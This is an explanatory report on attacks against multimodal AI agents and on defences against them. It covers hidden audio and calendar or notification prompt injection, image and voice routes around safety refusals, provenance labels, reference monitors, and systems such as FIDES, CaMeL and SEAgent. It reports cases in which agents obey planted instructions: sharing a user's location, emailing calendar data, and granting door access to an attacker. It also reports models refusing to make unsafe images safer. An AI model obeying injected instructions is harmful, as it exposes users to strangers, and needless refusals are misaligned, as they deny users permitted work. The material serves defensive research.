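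### Trials in a room and on a phone

The team therefore also played the attacks through the air. At half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the sound came from straight ahead and 28% when it came from the side. Distance generally weakened the attacks, especially the inaudible ones. Speech in a foreign language held up better over distance, succeeding in 10 of 12 tests on three further models at two to five metres. The study treats these tests as single cases and doesn't estimate a success rate from them.

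The attacks did not need precise timing. As the attacker's sound overlapped more with the user's speech, the attacks succeeded about as often or slightly more often, while the models completed the user's request less often.

Twenty volunteers from the laboratory then tried a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate its apps. They were 20 to 40 years old and had all passed a hearing test. Each volunteer asked the phone to check the weather and plan a journey, in ten trials for each of the three groups of attack, which gave 600 judgments. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the trials knew when an attack would come or what form it would take.

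The phone carried out the attacker's instruction in about 60% of trials with inaudible attacks, which the volunteers seldom noticed. The distorted attacks often worked but drew attention. With the confusing attacks, people often heard a voice but didn't understand the instruction. The researchers suggest this could be enough to avoid suspicion in a busy place, where an unfamiliar language in the background wouldn't seem unusual.

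In a separate demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location and sent the link to the attacker by text message. This is stronger evidence than a simulated tool call, because a product on sale completed the whole action. But the evidence is limited to one model of phone, and the researchers used laboratory equipment to produce the inaudible sound and recruited volunteers from their own laboratory. They reported their findings to Doubao, Qwen and other vendors but don't claim that any of them has confirmed or fixed the problem.

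### Which gate was missing

In all four cases the agent had legitimate access to the function it misused, but the check that could have stopped the stranger differed:

| Channel | Who can put content on it | What the agent did | Missing gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Anyone with the user's email address, if the calendar accepts the invitation | Opened windows, operated a boiler and lights, started a video stream | A check that the user had asked for the home action |
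| Phone notifications | Anyone who can message the user | Opened a window, saved a false memory, scheduled a daily task | A check that the user had understood the question |
| Uploaded pictures | Anyone whose picture the user uploads | Emailed calendar data to the attacker | User approval, which the "trust" setting had switched off |
| Microphone | Anyone who can play sound nearby | Shared the user's location by text message | A check that the instruction came from the user |

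The notification study shows how adding the same confirmation question everywhere can fail when the attacker influences both the question and how the user hears it. For calendars and notifications, the software can also record where the text came from, because it fetched the text itself. It can't do this for microphone audio until something has separated the voices.

### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that tries to detect a second speaker's words before the sound reaches the agent. Software first splits the recording into two tracks, one for the main voice and one for everything else. If the second track is loud enough to matter, the software converts the voice on each track into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It then transcribes the second track to check for meaningful words. The system blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, appears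 to come from a different speaker and contains meaningful speech.

This system compares two voices in the same recording, whereas a bank compares a caller's voice with a stored sample. The user therefore doesn't have to enrol, and the provider doesn't have to keep a voiceprint, which suits a device that several people use. But the system can't identify the user, so it has to treat the dominant voice as the user's.

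The study reports detection accuracy of up to 96%, but the defence's effect on attack success varied widely. Success fell from 70.55% to 2.32% for one of the two inaudible attack types, but only from 81.55% to 33.95% for the other. Averaged over all ten types, it fell from 49% to about 14%. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the team also tried two defences that added written instructions for the model, and these helped less. The model has already received the mixed sound by the time it reads such an instruction.

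The defence worked least well when other people were talking around the user. Out of 200 harmless requests in each setting, it wrongly blocked none in a station, one in street traffic, two on a bus and three in a park, but 28 (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a meeting. A colleague's remark in a meeting is loud, meaningful and in a different voice, so it meets all three conditions for an attack.

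False alarms matter more when real attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 contains an attack (an invented figure) and that the system detects 96% of attacks. Over 1,000 requests, it would probably catch the one attack, but it would also raise about five false alarms in street traffic, 140 in the cafeteria or 350 in the meeting. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user to confirm a doubtful request instead of blocking it, but they acknowledge that this has a drawback too. A person who has to answer "did you ask me to do that?" after every third request will probably stop using the agent in meetings or stop paying attention to the question.

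The comparison also depends on the two voices being different. According to the study, an attacker could replay the user's own speech or use a good clone, making the second track look like the user's. An attacker might also wait for the user to pause, which could leave only one voice in that part of the recording and nothing to compare it with. The published tests mostly use overlapping speech, so they don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapted in this way.

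## Safety rules enforced on one modality and not another

Some safety rules hold for typed requests but not for the same requests in a picture or a recording. Users can exploit this gap from their own accounts to reach an answer or feature the system protects, whereas the attacks through calendars and background sound involve a stranger. The system may enforce these rules with a *filter*, a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model, or a *trained refusal*, which the model learned from examples of requests to decline.

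### A filter in the wrong place

Suppose that a school gives pupils an AI homework assistant and doesn't want it to answer questions from this week's test. The developers add a filter that compares each typed message with the test paper. A pupil photographs question 4 and types "what's the answer to this?" The software handles the request in three steps:

1. The filter checks the typed words, finds nothing from the test and lets the message through.
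2. The vision component turns the photograph into numbers that the language model can process.
3. The model combines the photograph with the typed words and answers question 4.

The request isn't complete until step 3, after the only check has run. The filter correctly classified the words it received, so a longer list of test questions wouldn't help. Blocking the typed sentence would stop the pupil, but also most ordinary homework.

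For speech, the right place for the filter depends on how the product works. Many voice systems chain three programs: one turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third reads it aloud. Developers can run their existing text filter on the transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* instead describes a single model that handles incoming and outgoing audio together. This avoids delays between programs, but the model can answer without a transcript, so there is no obvious place for a text filter.

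### Is it privilege escalation?

Bhattarai and Vu call this fault "privilege escalation through modality shifting" and expect the problem to grow as agents accept more kinds of input. The argument that attackers take the easiest path also applies here, with modalities as the paths.

A *content rule* forbids the same answers to everyone, while an *authorisation rule* depends on who is asking. Neither should depend on the input modality, so if a school's assistant refuses a pupil's typed question but answers a photograph of it, the system has a fault under either kind of rule. But the pupil has escalated their privileges only if the assistant would have answered another user, such as a teacher, who typed the same question. If the school wants nobody to get test answers from the assistant, the pupil has broken a rule without gaining anyone else's access.

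Elsewhere in their paper, Bhattarai and Vu similarly separate authorisation security, which prevents actions a user is not permitted to perform, from overall safety, which includes harm done through permitted actions. For example, someone with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one. Their example of modality shifting is a request for instructions to make a dangerous compound. This is a matter of overall safety unless the operator would give the instructions to some users, such as licensed laboratories.

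Commercial products mix the two kinds of rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders for users the company knows or predicts to be under 18. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI doesn't report that users can avoid these limits by switching modality, but if a 15-year-old could get an adult's answer by speaking instead of typing, the comparison with privilege escalation would hold.

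The distinction affects the repair. If the school keeps its answer key in a separate tool for teachers, ordinary code can check the account before opening the tool, whether the request arrived as text, speech or a picture. If one model answers both pupils and teachers, the software must also recognise that a question comes from the test, which may be harder when the question is in a photograph. A content rule depends entirely on that recognition. Asking the pupil for a PIN would not help, because the pupil is not impersonating anyone.

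### Why refusals learned from text may not carry over

A language model doesn't refuse unsafe requests until developers train it to. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains that this training is standard for text, but that unsafe examples involving other modalities are much harder to collect. A model's response to an unsafe picture therefore depends partly on how well its safety training on text carries over to images.

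While processing a request, a model holds a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. By comparing unsafe requests with harmless ones, they can estimate a *refusal direction*, along which the point tends to move when the model refuses. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) estimated this direction separately for several modalities in three models. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and found them very similar, especially in the final layer. Each model therefore seems to use one refusal mechanism across modalities.

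A shared mechanism can still produce different results. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when h·r exceeds some threshold. Presenting the same request as an image shifts the point by δ, and the score becomes

(h + δ)·r = h·r + δ·r.

An unsafe request may fall below the threshold if δ·r is negative, and the model may refuse a harmless one if it is positive. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* warns of the positive case, in which the modality itself pushes safe inputs towards refusal. Its method strengthens refusal inside the model without retraining. In one test of unsafe video requests, it raised refusals by Qwen3-VL by 59.4%.

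*MMAligner* (2026) concluded that models answer unsafe requests with images because their refusal mechanism fails, rather than because they don't understand the pictures well enough to recognise the danger. The study gave four open-source models text-only requests and requests with images that had the same meaning. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by an average of 31.61% when images were used, and two of the models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of the unsafe requests with images. To identify the cause, the study checked whether the answers addressed the harmful intent.

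### How large the gaps are

The largest figures come from tests with disguised requests. *Beyond Text*, a study from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested seven leading models with 1,900 adversarial prompts. Some models that resisted every text-only attack failed more than 75% of the time when the researchers altered how the request looked or sounded, and the highest failure rate was 89%, for a version of Llama 4. Those figures combine the effect of the modality with the effect of the disguise. Simply converting technical requests into speech succeeded 25% of the time, which is a fairer measure of the effect of modality alone.

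In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used no disguises. They tested image editors, which take a picture and a written instruction, on 660 pictures with nine instructions each. Half the pictures were unsafe, in categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. Some instructions asked for something harmful, some were neutral ("adjust the brightness"), and some asked the editor to blur or tone down sensitive details.

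| System | Blocked harmful instructions | Blocked neutral edits to unsafe pictures | Blocked requests to make unsafe pictures safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen, through Alibaba's online service | 7.2% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen, run on the researchers' computers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of harmful instructions on safe pictures and 12.7% on unsafe ones. The two Qwen rows use the same underlying model, so the blocks in the online service must come from the software around the model.

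The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because brightening a violent picture is a different request from asking for more violence. Yang and colleagues count blocking the neutral edits as a success but admit that this is debatable, since the picture already exists and the edit may do no new harm. The refusals in the last column are harder to defend. Gemini and GPT Image refused about a fifth of requests to make unsafe pictures safer, nearly as often as they refused neutral edits to such pictures.

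Sexual content was the exception, with GPT Image allowing 60.4% of edits to safe pictures but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed 65.9% of edits to safe pictures and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have had over a decade to improve detectors for sexual images, whereas whether a picture is hateful often depends on context. The gap therefore isn't inherent in pictures. The tests used gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini, and both companies have since released newer models.

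### Where the gap is small or reversed

*SafeMT* (2025) found that every model it tested except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision was safer when a written description replaced the picture. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tested models on conversations in which the danger becomes clear only from context. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and Claude Opus 4.5 showed more awareness of the danger when given the picture than when given a description of the picture.

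In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced few unsafe answers with or without pictures, while the open models did worse in both cases. Across all five models, the rate of unsafe answers averaged 10.7% both in text and with pictures. In text, the rate was the same for both types of prompt, but with pictures it was 7.5% for one and 13.9% for the other. Usefulness changed more, with acceptable answers falling from about 67% in text to 48% with pictures, averaged over the two types. In one case that a count of unsafe answers would have missed, the open models responded well to a written question from someone considering suicide, but gave safe, unhelpful replies when a picture supplied part of the question.

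Evidence on speech is more limited. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared spoken and written versions of the same prompts. Phi4's answers tended to be more toxic when the prompt was spoken, and Qwen2's when it was written, though the differences were modest.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) shows a clear improvement over the company's earlier voice models. On OpenAI's difficult synthetic spoken prompts, the safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.97 for illicit behaviour, from 0.72 to 0.98 for self-harm, and from 0.57 to 0.84 for mental health. These prompts exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI aimed them at areas where it expected its existing models to do badly. On prompts from real users, the mental health score stayed at 0.90 and the emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, not a statistically significant change. OpenAI cautions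 that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real conversations, which are longer and more ambiguous.

The developers' other reports also compare each model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the reasoning version of GPT-5 as slightly safer than o3 on disallowed requests that combine text and images, and OpenAI reports a general improvement on such requests from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro of 0.10% on text safety and 0.33% on image safety. These comparisons can show whether a new model is worse on images than the last, but not whether a rule works equally well in both modalities, because a model may improve on images and still refuse a request less often when it is made through an image than when it is made in text.

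### Checking the whole request, and then the answer

The school could move its filter to the point where the software has both the photograph and the typed words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes such a check, in which a safety model that interprets both text and pictures examines all the user's input and blocks the request if any of it breaks the rules.

A safety check has to cover every type of input the product accepts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, for example, is a ready-made model that checks text and a single image, so a developer whose product also accepts recordings or several images at once would need more than this model. The checker must also receive the same version of the input as the main model. If the checker examines the original image but the main model receives a shrunken copy, hidden text of the kind Trail of Bits demonstrated could still get through.

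Checking the answer avoids some of these problems. If the assistant always replies in text, one filter on its replies can catch question 4 however the pupil asked it. OpenAI's image system checks the finished picture as well as the request. OpenAI used a related approach, *safe-completions*, to train GPT-5, based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is acceptable.

An output check can come too late, however. Blocking an agent's final message doesn't undo an email it has already sent. In a live conversation, the user may hear the start of an answer before the system stops it. OpenAI's voice system checks the conversation as it happens and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. If the answer is a picture or speech, the output filter also has to work in that modality.

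### Testing each rule in each modality

The most direct way to find a gap is to present the same request in every form the product accepts and compare the decisions. The test set should include harmless requests, so that a model can't score well by refusing every picture.

Testing every rule on every combination of inputs takes many requests. A product that accepts text, images, audio and video can receive them in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. With 11 rules, the number of categories that Yang and colleagues used, that makes 165 cases. Distinguishing a 95% refusal rate from a 90% one takes about 430 requests per case (at a 5% significance level and 80% power), or about 71,000 in total. At the 3.9 cents per request that Yang and colleagues paid for Gemini, these would cost about $2,800, a trivial amount for a large developer. It is harder to produce unsafe pictures, recordings and videos that match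 the written requests, and such examples are also scarce in training data.

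## Access rules that follow the channel a request came from

A ban on answering test questions should apply equally to typing, speech and photographs, but a rule about who may open the front door should depend on the channel. A tap on the owner's unlocked phone is good evidence of what the owner wants, a voice in the kitchen is weaker evidence, and a sentence in a stranger's invitation is no evidence. To apply such a rule, a system needs a record of the channel when it is about to act. In many of the faults described so far, the software had this record at the start but lost it before acting.

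### From a label to a decision

A control that keeps the record works in four steps:

1. Software outside the model attaches a *provenance label* to each piece of input, recording its channel and that channel's assurance level.
2. The software gives each request the lowest level among the inputs that influenced it.
3. The designer sets a required level for each action.
4. A *reference monitor*, a component outside the model that no request can bypass, allows the action only if the request's level is at least the required level.

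In symbols, let I(r) be the set of inputs that influenced request r, ℓ(i) the level of input i, and R(a) the level that action a requires. The monitor allows the action only if

min { ℓ(i) : i ∈ I(r) } ≥ R(a).

The rule takes the minimum instead of an average because the owner's question doesn't make a stranger's invitation any safer. If both are in the model's context, either may prompt its next action.

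The difficult part is working out I(r), because developers can't reliably tell which sentence prompted a model to act. The safe assumption is that everything the model has read in the conversation contributed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption but acknowledges that it may be too cautious. The paper describes a method that looks for a smaller set of messages that would lead to much the same answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can have a higher level if the smaller set leaves out the untrusted messages.

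The lowest-level rule is much older than language models. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model dealt with programs that read unreliable data and then change important files. In one version, the low-water-mark policy, a program's integrity level falls to the lowest level of anything it has read, and the program can then change only files at or below that level. An assistant that has read a stranger's invitation is like such a program, and the door lock is like the important file. A stricter version of Biba's model forbids a program to read anything below its own level, which would protect the lock but also rule out an assistant that reads email.

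### Settings, credentials and actions with the same effect

Suppose that sending a text as the owner requires level 2, but changing the setting that protects texts requires only level 1. Someone at level 1 can change the setting and then send the text. A sequence of steps is as demanding as its most demanding step, and an attacker can choose the least demanding sequence. The level that really protects action a is therefore

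E(a) = min over s of ( max over b in s of R(b) ),

where s is any sequence of steps that ends in a, and each step b counts at the level in force when the attacker reaches it. Here the direct route requires level 2, but the route through the setting requires only level 1, so E(a) is 1. Raising the setting to level 2 brings E(a) back to 2.

The same reasoning applies to passwords, reset codes and newly registered phones. In general, changing an access check or issuing a credential should require at least the same level of access as whatever it unlocks. Changes that only restrict access can require a lower level.

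The formula also implies that actions with the same effect should require the same level. Opening a garage that leads into the house should therefore require the same level as unlocking the front door. A stored routine that dims the lights and unlocks the door should require the level of its most sensitive action, whatever phrase starts it.

Someone has to notice that two actions have the same effect, and their names don't reliably show this. A home-built garage opener can avoid Alexa's PIN if its owner registers it as a "DOOR". Some equivalent actions involve other people. A text asking a neighbour with a spare key to let in the plumber can open the house as effectively as an unlock command, but it wouldn't appear on a list of device functions.

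### Five channels and six actions

In this invented example, a household's assistant takes input from five channels. Anyone can send the owner a message or invitation, so that channel has level 0. The kitchen speaker and the locked phone have level 1, because a person only has to be within earshot of the speaker or holding the phone. The car's dashboard has level 2, since the driver needs the key. The touchscreen of the unlocked phone has level 3.

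| Action (required level) | Messages and invitations (0) | Kitchen speaker (1) | Locked phone (1) | Car dashboard (2) | Unlocked phone, by touch (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights (1) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a text as the owner (2) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allow texts from the locked phone (2) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlock the front door (3) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
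| Open the garage, which leads into the house (3) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Register a new phone (3) | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The designer chose the levels for the lights, texts and the front door, and the other three follow from the rules. Allowing texts from the locked phone requires level 2 because sending a text does. The garage requires level 3 because it leads into the house. Registering a new phone also requires level 3, because the new phone would have level 3 once unlocked.

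The garage rule is inconvenient because it stops drivers from opening the garage from the dashboard, but without it a car thief or a parking attendant with the car key could walk into the house. If the owner fits a good lock to the door between the garage and the house, opening the garage no longer gives access to the house, and the required level can drop to 2, although the thief or attendant could still take things kept in the garage, such as bicycles.

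Each column covers requests that depend on only one channel, but a request can depend on several. Suppose the owner, who has level 3, types, "Dim the lights when my brother texts that he's here." The request also depends on an incoming text, and strangers can send texts, so it has level 0. The rule blocks it and the lights don't dim, even though the request is harmless.

### The five routes again

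In OpenClaw's voice fault, the code lost the record of who was speaking, and the path had no access check. Under these rules, input without a label has level 0, so the monitor would block the request at the tool, whichever code handled the speech. But the rules don't cover any path that bypasses the monitor. For example, a thief who logs in to the lock maker's own app can open the door without involving the assistant.

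In the Instagram resets, a weak channel issued credentials. A reset link gives access to the account, so sending one to a new address should require the same level as logging in. A stranger in a chat window has level 0. This rule can't stop another company from issuing a credential, as Jack Dorsey's mobile operator did. It also blocks an owner who has lost every means of logging in, so the service needs a separate recovery procedure.

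The Gemini lock-screen faults let people change settings through a weak channel. In the example, the locked phone has level 1 and the setting requires level 2, so the monitor blocks the change. However, the rule can miss a lasting change that doesn't look like a setting. SafeBreach got Gemini to remember a false name for the user, and a stored memory could just as easily contain an instruction. Stored text therefore has to keep the level it arrived with. If the memory software drops that level, it may later retrieve a stranger's text with the owner's level.

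In Nassi and colleagues' attack, the assistant treated the content of calendar invitations as commands. Under the rule, the user's "thanks" would have a high level, but the invitation in the same conversation would have level 0, so the resulting request would also have level 0 and the boiler would stay off. The rule fails when the owner uploads a photograph in which a stranger has hidden text, because the photograph gets the owner's level. A designer could give every upload level 0, but then, if adding calendar events required level 1, the assistant couldn't add a concert from a photograph of a poster.

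Background speech causes a similar problem, because one microphone recording mixes the owner's voice with a stranger's. The example therefore gives level 3 only to the unlocked phone's touchscreen. The microphone should have level 1 even when the phone is unlocked, since it picks up sound from anyone nearby.

This control does little to block the remaining route, where a rule is enforced on only one modality. The monitor can stop pupils from using a tool meant for teachers, but it can't detect a test question in a photograph.

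### Why the labels stay outside the model

Developers could instead write the labels into the model's input and train it to obey only the user. Bhattarai and Vu argue that such training can't guarantee that it will. Their theorem applies to systems that give a model trusted instructions and untrusted content as one stream of text and decide what counts as a command from the content alone. They claim that an attacker can always write something that such a system has a nonzero chance of treating as a trusted instruction. The same limit applies to a second model that checks the stream for attacks.

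Their proof is only a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion. They call any rule based on content forgeable "by construction" because the attacker also writes content. A tighter argument would be that if the system obeys a sentence from the user, and a stranger can put the same sentence in the same place in the stream, the system has no basis for treating the two differently. But developers may be able to keep strangers from using the same place by putting outside text between special markers and removing those markers from anything a stranger writes. The stream then contains some reliable evidence of origin, although the model still has to learn to act on it.

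Models don't always respect such boundaries. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose body contains text resembling a second email from a trusted sender. Even if the email tool alters the punctuation so that an ordinary program would read everything as one message, a model may read it as two. In tests on six models, forgeries of this kind succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3% to 100% of the time in web-page data. The model only had to mistake the text for a reliable record of who had sent the message, not for an instruction.

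The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not address how often attacks succeed. It applies equally to a model that an attacker can fool once in 20 attempts and one that an attacker can fool once in a million. If the attempts are independent, an attacker needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of fooling the first model and about 693,000 for the second. Training that lowers the rate is therefore worthwhile, especially for cases the monitor misses. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce the rate of successful attacks, but they want forbidden actions to be impossible, which requires a check in ordinary code.

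Their proposed architecture, Trinity, has three parts:

- *Action governance* limits the model to choosing from a fixed list of actions. The model proposes an action, ordinary code decides whether the policy allows it, and a separate program carries it out.
- *Information-flow control* puts labels on documents, memories and outputs, and blocks transfers such as copying a confidential file into a public chat.
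- *Privilege separation* divides the agent into a planner that reads untrusted material but can't operate sensitive tools, and a worker that operates the tools but doesn't read the raw material.

Bhattarai and Vu also state a theorem that if the gate works correctly and covers every action, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. In practice, the hard part is writing the right policy and sending every tool request through the gate.

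One of their sample policies is weaker than the lowest-level rule because it restricts access to confidential data only when the *most recent* input is untrusted. An instruction set to trigger when the user says "thanks", as in the attacks on Gemini, would get past this policy because the most recent input would then be the user's. Their example labels also use a single scale from untrusted to confidential, although a stranger's letter to a doctor can be both. They set design targets, including a typical authorisation delay under 50 milliseconds and a loss of less than 10% in task success, but report no measurements.

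### What the lowest-level rule costs

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tested a control close to the plain lowest-level rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to perform office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 malicious ones, which attackers try to trigger by hiding instructions in the data the agent reads.

152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent that had no policy checks. The researchers then added ordinary code that blocked most consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted data. No attacks succeeded with this code in place, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. FIDES, the researchers' own design, also allowed no successful attacks.

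| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The basic agent lost half its usefulness because its trust level could only go down. In many banking tasks, for example, the user asked the agent to follow instructions in a file. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocked the requested payment. The loss was smaller on travel tasks because the policy allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted data.

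These figures come from runs without attacks, which are easier to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that AgentDojo's attacks sometimes overwrite information needed for the ordinary task, so that even a perfect agent would fail the task.

The security result needs two qualifications. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded some successful attacks, which the researchers reclassified after inspecting them by hand. In some of these cases, the policy had blocked the action, but AgentDojo counted the attempt as a success. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, and a developer securing a real product doesn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

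### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES makes the agent's trust level drop more slowly by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans its actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and add an event to the calendar if one of them requests a meeting. The software stores the text of the emails and shows the planning model only a placeholder for each. The planning model can then ask an isolated model, which has no tools, whether any email requests a meeting, and accept only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and names, and the planning model passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

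A "yes" can't contain a hidden instruction, so a designer may let the planner see it without lowering the level of the whole conversation. But a stranger can still influence the answer. That may be acceptable when the question is whether someone has requested a meeting, but not when it is whether to unlock the door, because a false "yes" would let an attacker in. Instructions in an email may also cause the isolated model to write a misleading summary, even if they can't make the agent use another tool.

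Costa and colleagues didn't restrict answers this way in the AgentDojo tests because they found it unnecessary for most tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with policy checks. With the reasoning model o1, the advantage was 16 points, partly because o1 made better use of the placeholders. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may lose fewer tasks. The extra questions also take time and computing power, but the researchers didn't measure how much.

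Hiding the text isn't enough by itself. When the researchers turned off the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could still open the hidden text and carry on as normal.

### A plan the stranger can't change

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains that one model receives the user's trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, with no tools, extracts information from outside content when the program needs it. Outside content therefore can't add a step to the program, but it can still affect the values the program uses. The software labels each extracted value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks the labels before each tool runs.

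*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes an owner asking an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and grant access. But an attacker had added text containing a different ID to the message, and CaMeL granted access to the attacker. It is unclear from this account whether CaMeL's policy checks were switched on.

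A policy could require the ID to come from a trusted source, but if it treated every message as untrusted, it would also block the owner's honest request. The label "recent messages" is too broad to distinguish the two cases when several people wrote the messages, so the software has to record who sent each part of the message and verify that the ID came from the daughter's account.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports independent tests in which CaMeL's protection depended heavily on its policy checks. In one category of tests with the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded when the checks were off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

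Two attacks also succeeded without policy checks in a category where the separate planner should have been enough to stop them. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could run whatever tool the file named, which gave the file's author control over the steps as well as the values. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independently developed systems have trouble with such cases. The user has asked the agent to obey the document, so a rule that separates the user's instructions from outside content doesn't determine whether the agent should.

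CaMeL also takes longer to run than simple filters. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to writing a program for each task, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the isolated model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that developers must also fully describe the format of each tool's results, because the planner writes code to handle a result before seeing it. The paper calls this a modest, one-time task.

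### Labels on tools

SEAgent, the system proposed in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, records how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and compares the path with a list of forbidden patterns. It doesn't hide text from the model. If the information leading to a tool call came from an unfiltered external source, one pattern blocks sensitive tools that can make changes. Another blocks sensitive tools when an untrusted agent is anywhere on the path, even if a trusted agent makes the final request.

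No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, though this result depends on correct labels. Against an unprotected agent, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time on AgentDojo and about 7% to 80% of the time on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. InjecAgent is a benchmark whose 80 tools include ones that could cause financial or physical harm.

The study measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so it doesn't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks SEAgent can complete while blocking the attacks. There, SEAgent was more accurate than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool (75% against 70%) and with three or more (68% against 63%), but less accurate with two (71% against 79%). In a separate test with its memory component switched on, average accuracy was 68% against 73%, and a task with one tool took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. The decision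 itself took 3 to 6 milliseconds in tests with several agents, but those tests didn't enforce any policies.

SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in the first set of API-Bank tests. In both, the agent read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also give strangers a way to influence those tools, because anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages.

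Developers will also make mistakes when they label large numbers of tools. The researchers had both OpenAI's o1 and people label the InjecAgent tools. Overall agreement between them was 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but only 0.77 on how sensitive each tool was, the label that matters most when deciding what to block. For example, o1 rated a tool that opens web addresses as low sensitivity, while the people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site.

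People can make similar mistakes. The FIDES tests treated the amount of a bank transaction as trusted data but its description as untrusted. One task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction, and the agent did so after seeing a large amount. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger may be able to trigger the password change by sending a large payment, without including any text.

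Owners usually notice when an action's required level is too high, because the assistant refuses something they want, but a level that is too low causes no trouble until someone exploits it. Unlisted actions should therefore require the highest level until a person has reviewed them. SEAgent instead allows any action that doesn't match a pattern, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default.

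### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) identifies such harm as a feature that distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks on models that only answer questions. Chu also argues that a control on one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. Chu classified the survey's 116 papers alone, so its counts of which dangers lack defences are less certain than the general point.

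Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes such a combination in a coding assistant. A stranger writes a public post asking for information from a company's private code. The assistant is allowed to read the post, read the private code and write a public reply, but doing all three gives the stranger the information. Preventing this requires labels that record confidentiality as well as trust. After reading the post and the code, the assistant holds material that is both untrusted and private, so the policy blocks the public reply.

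Labels of this kind can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In another example, Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya containing early sales figures and an email from Marco asking about them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read text based on both, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the assistant could have replied to him without approval.

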